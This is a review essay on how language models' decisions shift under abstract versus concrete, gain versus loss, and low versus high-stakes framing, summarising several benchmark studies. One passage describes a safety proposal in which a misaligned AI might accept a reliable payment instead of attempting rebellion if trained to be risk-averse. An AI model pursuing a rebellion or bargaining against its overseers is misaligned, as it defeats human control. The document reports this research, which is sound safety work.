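# Abstract and concrete framing in the decisions of language models

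## What it means to state a decision abstractly or concretely

People now ask large language models to make decisions, such as which offer to accept or whether to trust a supplier. To find out how a model chooses, researchers give it small decision problems, framed abstractly or concretely, and record what it picks. An abstract framing states the decision with little beyond options, numbers, rules or general principles. A concrete framing puts the same decision in a described situation with named actors, a setting and stakes. Models often choose differently in the two versions, and so do people.

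A decision stated abstractly might be a choice between option A, which pays $40,000 for certain, and option B, which pays $100,000 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing.

Here is the same decision stated concretely. Ruth manages a dental clinic. An insurer has refused to pay for a batch of treatments and now offers her $40,000 to drop the matter. Her lawyer thinks arbitration would give her a 50% chance of getting $100,000 and a 50% chance of getting nothing. Wages are due on Friday. What should she do?

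The two problems are structurally equivalent because the options, probabilities and dollar amounts are the same in both. But the concrete version adds an opponent, a lawyer whose estimate may be off, a deadline and staff wages. The wages probably matter most. If the clinic cannot pay its staff without the $40,000, losing at arbitration is much worse for Ruth than the stated payoff of zero suggests, and a sensible adviser could tell her to settle while picking B in the abstract version. Structural equivalence covers only the stated payoffs, so when a chooser switches between the two versions, the switch needs explaining but isn't automatically an error.

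### What the numbers recommend

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EV(A) = 1 × $40,000 = $40,000
EV(B) = 0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $50,000

A risk-neutral chooser compares only these two figures and takes B. A risk-averse chooser is willing to give up some expected value for certainty and may well take A. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the same proportions, $40 for sure against a 50% chance of $100, to illustrate the risk aversion it proposes to train into AI systems.

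Economists usually model risk aversion by assuming that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. If the worth of a sum is its square root, A is worth 200 and B is worth half of 316, or 158. A sure $25,000 is also worth 158, so $25,000 is B's certainty equivalent, the sure amount this chooser would value the same as the gamble. A certainty equivalent is more informative than a single choice because it shows how much expected value someone will give up for certainty, which here is half.

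Neither attitude is a mistake. Some problems, though, have an answer that no attitude to risk can change, at least for a chooser who cares only about its own payoff. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, use these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
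|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it earns you more whatever the other player does. But two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

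Robinson and Burden had a language model write stories around this table and told it to leave out the numbers. In one story the players are the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and the outcomes include a short-term boost to one side's reputation. A reader has to guess whether that boost is worth 5 on a scale where the other side's frustration is worth 0. Adding detail to a story makes it harder to be sure that the concrete version still has the structure of the abstract one.

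### Rewording, adding a setting, making it real

Experimenters who study framing change one of three things, and readers of their results often confuse them.

Two versions of a decision may state the same facts in different words. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, describes the best-known case, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. One group of participants chose between saving 200 of them for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and about 75% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, and about 75% took the gamble. The two pairs of options describe the same outcomes, and the expected number of survivors is 200 in every option. The two groups' choices violated description invariance, the principle in decision theory that a preference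 should not depend on how the options are described. Kühberger reports that across more than 40 studies modelled on the original, people chose the sure option 63% of the time under gain wording and 41% under loss wording. In one follow-up, the effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both the 200 saved and the 400 dead, so part of the effect may come from what each wording leaves out.

Tests of language models follow this design closely. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) pairs every scenario with a version that states the same facts in the opposite wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) keeps the decision, background and consequences fixed and varies the wording between gain and loss.

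Adding a setting, as with Ruth's clinic, is different because it usually introduces considerations that the bare version lacked, so description invariance applies much less. Kühberger similarly distinguishes equivalent rewordings from frames that stress different aspects of an issue, such as describing government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as an expense. Responding differently to such frames is not obviously irrational.

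Finally, experimenters may keep the wording and the setting the same but tell the chooser that the outcome is real. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) does this with language models. The models first choose among gambles for abstract tokens, then choose among the same gambles with the tokens tied to a consequence, such as computer processors or money for a person on whose behalf the model decides. In similar experiments with people, the experimenter can pay participants in cash, whereas a model only gets an extra sentence in its prompt, which it may or may not treat as true.

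### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

A name is the smallest setting anyone can add to a game. In a 2004 experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 48 people played seven rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with identical payoffs, but some were told it was the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game". Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the "Community" name, according to a table of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2023).

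The other results in the table are less striking than that famous one. A single-round version with 448 players found a gap of 18.5 points. Several other experiments found no significant difference, and in one with 52 players, which compared "Community" with "Banker", the gap was 8.9 points in the opposite direction. Bernold and colleagues tested 188 people, who decided how much money to put into a common pot. Over repeated rounds, people gave more under the "Community" name than under "Wall Street", but in the one-round version the name made no difference. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) even reports higher contributions in the "Wall Street" game. These results suggest that a name can change cooperation substantially, but that the size and even the direction of the change are hard to predict.

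A game's name might affect how people play by changing what they want or what they expect from each other. The evidence leans towards expectations. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, the effect vanished once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs about the others. The 448-player experiment had a companion version in which players moved in turn, so the second mover had nothing to guess, and there the name had no effect. Expectations would be irrelevant to a player who cared only about the payoffs in the table, because defecting is dominant. They matter to people who are willing to cooperate with cooperators, and who can therefore play differently under the two names without any change in values.

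The nameless version of a decision can act as a frame of its own rather than a neutral baseline. In *What does “clean” really mean?*, Engel and Rand (2014) had 809 Americans play one round of a game for small sums. One group read neutral instructions, another read that they were on a team with the other player, and another that they were competitors setting prices in a market. (A further group, told to protect themselves jointly against losses, gave mixed results.) Cooperation was about the same under the neutral wording and the team story, and substantially lower under the market story. Engel and Rand conclude that people who get no context supply their own, and that these people supplied a cooperative one. They acknowledge that the team story may instead have been too weak to raise cooperation further.

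Context doesn't always matter. *Neutral versus loaded instructions in a bribery experiment* (2006) compared abstract wording with an openly described bribery situation and found no significant difference. It had only 18 independent observations per version, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

### What people say they would pay

The closest human precedent for the effect of real outcomes comes from economists who compare what people say they would pay for something with what people actually pay. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 2.60, in line with the usual claim that hypothetical answers are two or three times too high. The median was only 1.35, because a few very large ratios, the largest about 25, raise the mean. Murphy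 and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from an earlier meta-analysis and found that one of its main conclusions, a difference between asking what people would pay and asking what they would accept, depended on two extreme values.

In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, a more recent study of ordinary purchases, Schmidt and Bijmolt put the average overstatement lower still, at 21%. The gap also seems to grow with the amount. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated $7.18 corresponds to a real payment of $3.89, a ratio of 1.84, while a stated $26.55 corresponds to $10.24, a ratio of 2.59. Anyone who checked only small hypothetical amounts would therefore underestimate how much people overstate large ones.

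### Stability, consistency and correlation

Stability means making the same choice when the wording, the order of the options or the answer format changes but the task does not. Consistency means showing the same tendency across larger changes, such as a new domain, a higher stake or a different beneficiary. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) includes a simple check of stability in a decision model called Jev. Jev was slightly unstable in one problem with loss wording, choosing the certain option in all 250 runs when that option came first and in 235 of 250 when it came second.

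Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, built both into one design. They asked models general questions of principle, each in ten paraphrases, and then posed particular cases in which the same principle was at issue. The paraphrases bear on stability and the cases on consistency. Their simplest measure is the absolute difference between two probabilities:

D = |Pr(principle | context) − Pr(principle)|

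If a model endorses risk neutrality in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in four of ten cases, D is |0.4 − 0.9| = 0.5. A model can score perfectly on stability and still have a large D.

Researchers usually measure how well a test forecasts behaviour with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that a high score on the test goes with no particular tendency in the behaviour. Values in between are harder to picture, but Kühberger gives an equivalent for the framing effect in the disease problem, where an r of about 0.28 is like raising a success rate from 36% to 64%. If half of a group of models pass a test and half of the group later behave well, r = 0.28 means that 64% of the models that passed behave well, compared with 36% of those that failed. This is far better than a coin toss, but it would still be reckless to approve any single model because it passed.

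A high correlation between hypothetical values and market behaviour also doesn't show that the hypothetical values are the right size. Murphy and colleagues cite a comparison in which the two correlated at 0.89, but hypothetical answers can rank goods in nearly the right order and still overstate the value of every one.

### What a good answer to a bare problem leaves open

Suppose a model chooses option B in all of a hundred runs of the bare version of Ruth's decision. It may maximise expected value wherever it can. Or it may treat anything that looks like a textbook exercise as a request for the textbook answer, and stop calculating expected value once the problem mentions a clinic and a payday. The hundred answers fit both explanations equally well, and a thousand more of the same kind would not distinguish them. Performance on logic puzzles can also depend on what the puzzle is about.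 Repeating the bare problem measures whether the model's answer is stable, but showing that it follows a general decision rule would also require testing whether it chooses consistently when the details change.

The reverse inference is equally unreliable. If the model advises Ruth to settle, it may have abandoned expected value, or it may have applied a consistent rule to the extra fact about wages. To distinguish these explanations, a tester needs further cases. The tester can remove the wages, or keep them and give the clinic a large reserve, and see which change brings the model back to B.

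This matters a great deal for some safety proposals. Forethought argues that a misaligned AI system (one with goals its makers did not intend) might accept a modest, reliable payment rather than attempt a risky rebellion, if it is risk-averse. Developers can train that attitude only on small gambles, so *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* studies whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to astronomically high ones.

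A firm that sells advice software to small businesses might test its model on 500 bare gambles, find it risk-neutral in nearly all of them, and write "risk-neutral" in the product documentation. But the firm has learned only how the model handles bare gambles, and its customers will be sending in cases like Ruth's.

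## Gains and losses: the same gamble as a formula and as a story

As in the disease problem, people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and take risks when choosing between losses. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models a pair of problems that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised in 1979 to show this. In the gain version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the loss version, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000 at even odds. Most people take the sure option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version.

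Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a change from a reference point, and the diminishing worth of extra dollars applies to these changes. Suppose again that the worth of a sum is its square root. A sure gain of $500 is then worth 22.4 and a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth 15.8, so the sure gain is better. For losses the same figures are negative, and the gamble is better because −15.8 is higher than −22.4. Someone who took square roots of the totals instead would prefer the sure $1,500 both times, by 38.7 to 38.2. In prospect theory, losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, but this matters less for most of the experiments here.

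### Seven stories with the same odds

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) looked for this switch in five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its "thinking" mode. o3 and the thinking version of Claude are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every problem had three options with the same expected value of half a point: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points.

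Payne put these options into three civilian stories (a business merger, a career change and the last two minutes of a championship game) and four geopolitical ones (a naval crisis, a trade dispute, and a border dispute told once in English and once in French). Each story had a gain version and a loss version, and each of the five models answered each version 25 times. With 800 answers to a purely mathematical version, the total is 2,550 decisions. The table pools the five models.

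| Story | Sure option, gain version | Sure option, loss version | Riskiest option, gain version | Riskiest option, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 88.8% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 85.6% |
| Border dispute (English) | 67.5% | 25.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Naval crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Border dispute (French) | 40.0% | 24.8% | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
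| Trade dispute | 82.1% | 88.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | 4.8% | 0% |

The championship story fits prospect theory almost perfectly. The merger story shows almost no effect when the models are pooled, but the models differed. GPT-4o and the thinking version of Claude became more cautious in the loss version, while the other three became very slightly bolder. In the career story, every model shows the opposite of what the theory predicts.

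Payne's abstract says that military stories produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but this is hard to reconcile with his championship results. He scored the sure option 0, the middle option 1 and the riskiest option 2. The average score rose from the gain version to the loss version by between 1.40 and 1.84 in the championship, depending on the model, but never by more than 0.64 in the geopolitical stories. In the geopolitical stories, the models mostly moved from negotiating to a proportionate response, and in the three English ones they escalated only once in more than 700 answers.

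### The mathematical version

Payne also gave only two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, the same odds in mathematical notation. Payne set the value of a change equal to its size, V(Δ) = Δ, and asked for the action with the highest expected value. The models could answer that they were indifferent, and o3 did so in all 200 of its answers and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. When Payne ran the problem again and required a single choice, both models chose the certain half point in all 399 valid answers. Framing the problem as a gain or a loss made no difference.

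This test can't fully support Payne's conclusion that the models reason perfectly about symbols and that their biases come from the language of the stories. V(Δ) = Δ is an instruction to be risk-neutral, and the three options tie for a risk-neutral chooser, so "indifferent" is the correct answer. A person who hated losses would give the same answer if they could do the algebra.

The loss version also contains very little loss. It starts from a number below zero, such as −3, where the gain version starts from zero. But the notation expresses outcomes as changes from the starting position, so the possible changes are 0, +0.5, +1 and +2 in both versions. Besides removing the story, Payne added an objective that the stories didn't have and removed nearly everything that could feel like losing. The forced choice is slightly more informative, because the stated objective doesn't specify how to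 break a tie and both models chose the certain option.

### What half a point is worth

The stories have a different problem. Payne treats the options as equally good because they have the same expected number of points, but a coach in a championship game wants to win. Suppose, for simplicity, that nothing else changes the score before the end:

| | Half a point for certain | 50% chance of one point | 25% chance of two points |
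|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of winning if tied | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of winning if 1.5 points behind | 0% | 0% | 25% |

A coach who is tied should take the certain half point, and a coach who is 1.5 points behind should take the riskiest gamble available. Both choices maximise the chance of winning, so neither has to be explained by a special attitude to losses.

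In Payne's gain version the game is tied. In his loss version the team trails by 15 points, and the options can only stop the opponent from scoring up to two more points, so on the stated numbers no option can win. The only hint of a way back is that the riskiest option is described as an all-out offensive to keep the game from becoming unwinnable. In an answer that Payne prints, GPT-4o chose that option, reasoning that a cautious approach could not close a 15-point gap in two minutes. A sensible coach would say roughly the same, so the most dramatic result in the study is weak evidence about whether models obey prospect theory. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* notes that, in general, a choice between gambles depends both on attitude to risk and on how much the chooser values having more of the good.

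The other stories also change the facts along with the wording. The loss version of the career story mentions widespread layoffs, and a guaranteed job is worth more to someone who may soon lose theirs. Ruth's unpaid wages worked the same way. The layoffs could explain why the effect is reversed. In the border dispute, negotiating means giving up half of your own territory in the loss version but acquiring half of a disputed region in the gain version.

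Two answers from o3 suggest that such facts mattered. In each, the model calculated that the three options tied on points and then decided on other grounds, such as casualties, the unity of its allies and the danger of rewarding an incursion. A tied calculation leaves the decision open, so these answers don't show narrative overriding mathematics, which is how Payne interprets them. The ties may also explain why he found no significant correlation between how often models calculated expected values and how strongly the gain and loss versions affected them.

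Payne shows that choices can differ greatly even when the odds and points are identical, but isolating the effect of gain and loss wording requires keeping the facts fixed.

### The same facts in opposite wording

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, by Aadithya Chandramouli and Jeremy Gernand, uses four short scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option keeps a third of what is at risk, and the risky option keeps either everything or nothing. In the loss wording of the outbreak, "200 people are saved for certain" becomes "400 people will die for certain".

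Given only the scenario, the six models chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording and 5% to 70% under loss wording. The gap between the two wordings ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4o, which had shown no effect in Payne's mathematical version, had a gap of 41 points.

In some runs, the models could also open up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered topics including cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows the gap between gain and loss wording, in percentage points.

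| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Seventeen of the 18 gaps with cards are smaller than the same model's gap without them. But only two, GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two, passed the test Chandramouli and Gernand had set, which required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within 10 points of zero. For Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew again as the limit rose from two cards to four.

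The cards are a poor test of whether more detail, up to a point, makes a model less sensitive to wording, because most of their details count against the gamble. Under gain wording the models already chose the safe option nearly every time, so a push towards safety could show up only under loss wording. That would narrow the gap between the two wordings even if wording mattered as much as before. The prompt format also changed between no cards and two, because the models now had the extra step of picking their cards.

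For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario, in which 400 people will die. Without that scenario, their gaps were 3 points or less. The scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, so the models may have been repeating a pattern from their training data, or they may have reacted to the explicit mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation. They did test paraphrases, and without cards these alone moved the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A single vignette in a single wording is not enough to measure how sensitive a model is to framing.

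### Preferences and beliefs

Framing effects can occur without a story. Bini and colleagues put the dollar problem from the start of this section to four large models, 100 times each. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always took the sure gain and always gambled on the loss. Llama 3 70B always took the sure option for both. The problem has no characters or setting, and unlike Payne's notation, it doesn't specify what the model should maximise. These results are strong evidence against the idea that removing the story makes models impartial.

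Its own weakness is that the problem is famous, so the models may have learned the typical human answers along with the question. They also saw both versions in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately.

The dollar problem was one of 16 questions that Bini and colleagues put to 12 models. Six concern preferences, such as how much risk to accept at known odds, and ten concern beliefs, such as what a run of coin flips implies about the next one. Most of the belief questions have a correct answer. Newer and larger models answered the belief questions correctly more often, but their answers to the preference questions were more like people's, including the inconsistencies. The clearest case is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave mostly rational answers on all ten belief questions and mostly human-like answers on five of the six preference questions.

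The distinction between belief and preference helps explain Payne's result. His mathematical version has a correct answer, so it resembles a belief question, while his stories call for a preference. A model can be excellent at belief questions and still reverse its preferences. GPT-4 answered a question about base rates correctly 100 times out of 100 and reversed itself in the dollar problem just as often.

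Bini and colleagues also tested whether prompts could reduce the models' biases. Asking a model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only 4.3%. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a request to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced rational answers by about 29% on the three questions drawn from that theory.

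### Reasoning models and newer models

All of these models are now old. The data in *Behavioral Economics of AI* date from 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were leading models. GPT-5 and its successors have since replaced GPT-4o and o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has replaced Sonnet 4, and the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series have replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro. Chandramouli and Gernand ran their tests in November 2026, but on models more than a year old, none of them reasoning models. Even the newest models in the studies below, such as GPT-5.2, have successors.

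Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on bare gambles and found two groups. The choices of reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, closely matched those of a risk-neutral calculator, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain the difference. The ordinary version of one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, behaved like the conversational models, while its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models.

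Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing. This means something different from what it meant in the dollar problem. In one of their pairs, the gain version offers an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The loss version turns both amounts into losses, so it describes different outcomes. They count a model as consistent if it switches options between the two versions:

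consistency = 1 − average of |Pr(option | gain) − (1 − Pr(option | loss))|

A risk-neutral chooser gambles for the gain, because 4,000 is more than 3,500, and accepts the certain loss for the same reason. This switch earns a perfect score. Someone who follows the usual human pattern switches the other way, taking the certain gain and gambling on the loss, and also earns a perfect score. A cautious person who takes the certain amount both times gets zero. The measure can't separate the human pattern from risk neutrality, so the correlations with the risk-neutral calculator are the better evidence.

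How the odds are presented also affects the models' choices. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the conversational models' choices moved much further from expected value. The leading reasoning models changed only moderately, though several smaller open reasoning models changed a lot.

Payne, by contrast, found no systematic difference between reasoning models and the rest. In the championship story, o3's score rose by 1.64 and that of the thinking version of Claude by 1.68, well within the range of the others. The two findings are compatible because in Ge and colleagues' gambles one option has the higher expected value, so careful calculation is enough to choose between them. Payne's options all have the same expected value, so even a model that calculates perfectly has to decide on some other basis.

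Being able to calculate may also not be enough to keep a model's advice from changing with the wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* covers 240 decisions about matters such as medical treatment and investments. Each prompt states either the chance of a good outcome or the chance of not getting it, and the model answers yes, no or uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that did well on bare gambles, changed its answer between the two wordings in 32.6% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 33.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.8%. The changes were mostly mild, since across all seven models tested, 98% of changes were to or from "uncertain", and the advice flipped between yes and no in fewer than 1% of cases.

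In a smaller test with three models, stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the rate at which the models' answers differed when they were given the same prompt twice. Instructing the models to work out the complementary probability and rely on the underlying numbers cut the changes only to 22.8%. Instructions also had a limited effect in the experiments with the rational investor.

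Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested several newer models on small money gambles. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano took the gamble in at least 94% of trials when it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10% when it had the lower. Across the nine models in this test, losses weighed between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as equal gains; the standard estimate for people is about 2.25. Two of the models also made choices in a stock-trading version, and in most conditions they picked the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time, so a realistic setting doesn't always stop a model from choosing by expected value.

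When the options tied, most models took the sure one. Payne's options always tied, and so did those in half of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios. Small differences in wording or story can decide a choice between tied options, so these experiments may overstate the effect of framing when one option is clearly better. Choices between tied options also can't determine a model's certainty equivalent.

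## A sure amount or a coin flip: tokens, dollars and realistic cases

A tester finds a chooser's certainty equivalent by keeping the gamble fixed and varying the sure amount until the choice switches. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Luhan Mikaelson, Robert Adragna, Emmett Brosowsky and Hayley Clatterbuck of the research organisation Rethink Priorities did this with bare tokens, dollars, tokens for a particular recipient and realistic cases. Because the method stays much the same, their results show how much a model's attitude to risk changes as a problem becomes more concrete.

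### Twenty tokens or nothing

The basic item offers a choice between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip that pays 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens have no stated use. The coin flip has an expected value of 10, and the sure amount runs from 5 to 15. Each model faced each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of runs in which the model took the sure amount x:

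Pr(sure | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which this curve crosses 50%, which is −a/b. The risk premium is the expected value that a chooser gives up for certainty:

risk premium = expected value − certainty equivalent

A model that switches at 8 tokens has a risk premium of 2 tokens, or 20% of the expected value. A risk-neutral model has a premium of zero, and a model that likes risk has a negative one. (Parts of the paper use the opposite sign.)

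A risk-neutral model's curve usually crosses 50% at 9.5 rather than 10. Such a model gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11, but at 10 the options tie. The curve crosses 50% at 9.5 if the model takes the sure 10, and at about 10.5 if it gambles. Any crossing point from 9.5 to 10.5 is therefore compatible with risk neutrality, and differences within that range may reflect only how a model breaks ties.

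Mikaelson and colleagues used this item to test stability in four recent models. They rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, including as legal language and as the narration of a detective film, and tried about 30 extra sentences, such as a remark that it is Tuesday. They also changed the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the sure amounts appeared all together or one at a time. The certainty equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by no more than 0.2 tokens under any of these changes, leaving aside the most variable fifth of the rewrites and extra sentences. Those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved by between 0.4 and 1.5 tokens, and moved most when the sure amounts appeared one at a time.

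The paper's text describes Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other three models. This must be a slip, because the figures measure variation and Opus 5 has the highest ones, which makes it the least stable of the four.

### From $10 to $10 million

Replacing tokens with dollars adds very little detail, but it lets the experimenter change the stakes. Here the gamble pays half or one and a half times its expected value, so it pays $5 or $15 when the expected value is $10, and $5 million or $15 million when it is $10 million. The models are told the expected value, so they don't have to calculate it, and are asked to reason before answering.

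| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Certainty equivalent at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% | $9.2 million |

Two smaller open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake.

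A chooser who values money by its square root would give up 6.7% of the expected value at every stake, so that kind of risk aversion can't explain a premium that grows with the stake. A person with savings would show a growing premium, because $10 hardly changes their total wealth and $10 million changes it greatly. But the prompt doesn't mention any savings.

The models also differ from people who answer hypothetical questions. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), from which the Rethink Priorities team adapted its method, multiplied payoffs of a few dollars by 20, 50 and 90. People became much more cautious when the larger payoffs were real, but changed little when they were hypothetical. Four of the six models became more cautious as the stakes rose, even though their dollars were hypothetical too. The comparison is loose because the models' stakes rose a million-fold.

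Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the four models may be reproducing human caution from their training data, or that safety training makes them more careful when more is at stake. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) found some earlier evidence that training has an effect. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, to be helpful, honest and harmless. Afterwards, it described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its answers. It also put less money than the original model into a risky investment, especially when the amounts were large. It is unknown whether the same happens in models as large as Opus 5.

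GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly stable with 20 tokens, but it gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million. Someone who tested it only with small sums would wrongly conclude that it always maximises expected value.

### Tokens for oneself, a person or another AI

The models next chose between the same token options for a specified recipient, either themselves, a person or another AI system. When they chose for someone else, they had to estimate what that recipient would prefer. The table shows their certainty equivalents in tokens.

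| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

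Mikaelson and colleagues count five models that distinguish between recipients: Kimi, Opus, GLM, Gemini and Llama. Llama's inclusion is doubtful because all three of its readings lie between 9.5 and 10.5, so it may be risk-neutral for everyone and break ties differently. The evidence is much stronger for Kimi, Opus and GLM, which switched more than a full token earlier for a person than for themselves. Even their premiums are a little smaller than they look. The paper gives Opus's premium for a person as 2.02 tokens, but a risk-neutral model that takes the sure option in a tie would already show a premium of half a token.

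Being more careful with a person's tokens makes sense if the model expects the person to be risk-averse, as most people are. The paper also says that people are often more cautious when they decide for others, but the meta-analysis it cites, *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), found no overall difference across 49 studies between deciding for oneself and deciding for someone else. For financial gains, which are the closest match to the token game, people were more cautious when deciding for themselves. The models' extra caution with a person's tokens therefore probably doesn't copy a general human habit.

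### Processors, steering and money

Up to this point, the tokens were only a score. The researchers then told the models what the final number of tokens would determine. For an AI recipient, it would set either the number of extra processor cores the system got or how strongly its later answers were steered towards helpful and aligned behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10, so the gamble paid $200 or nothing.

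When these consequences changed the models' choices, they usually led to more caution. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain token version, 20 showed a statistically reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't react to any consequence, and Gemini reacted only to money for a person. Opus reacted to every consequence for an AI but not to money for a person, because it was already cautious when choosing for a person.

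Only two of the 20 reliable shifts exceed one token, the gap between neighbouring sure amounts. Both come from Opus when the tokens controlled steering. Its certainty equivalent fell by 1.06 tokens when the steering applied to Opus itself and by 1.18 when it applied to another AI.

Who receives the tokens and whether they are worth money seem to have separate effects that add up. Gemini switched 0.39 tokens earlier for a person than for itself, and another 0.67 tokens earlier when the person's tokens were worth money. The total difference between its own plain tokens and a person's money was 1.06 tokens.

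These shifts may not reflect attitudes to risk. A system's first few extra processor cores may be much more useful than the next few, and stronger steering may stop being an improvement at some point. A model whose choices took such diminishing returns into account would choose a sure, moderate amount even if it were neutral about risk.

### Thirteen realistic cases

The most concrete problems are 13 short vignettes. (The paper's text once mentions 14, but its list contains 13.) In six of them, the model advises or decides on human affairs: medical treatment, a pension fund, crops, a subway extension, a school curriculum and wildlife conservation. The other seven concern an AI system's own processing speed, user ratings, energy, training data, tools, autonomy or number of users. The payoffs are still numbers, and the gamble's two outcomes are still equally likely. In the crop vignette, for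 example, one variety has a guaranteed yield per hectare, and the other yields either 7 tonnes or 1.

Mikaelson and colleagues call a model strongly risk-averse if its premium is more than 20% of the expected value. By this standard, Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 vignettes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only about the pension fund. Otherwise, the five models in this comparison mostly stayed close to expected value.

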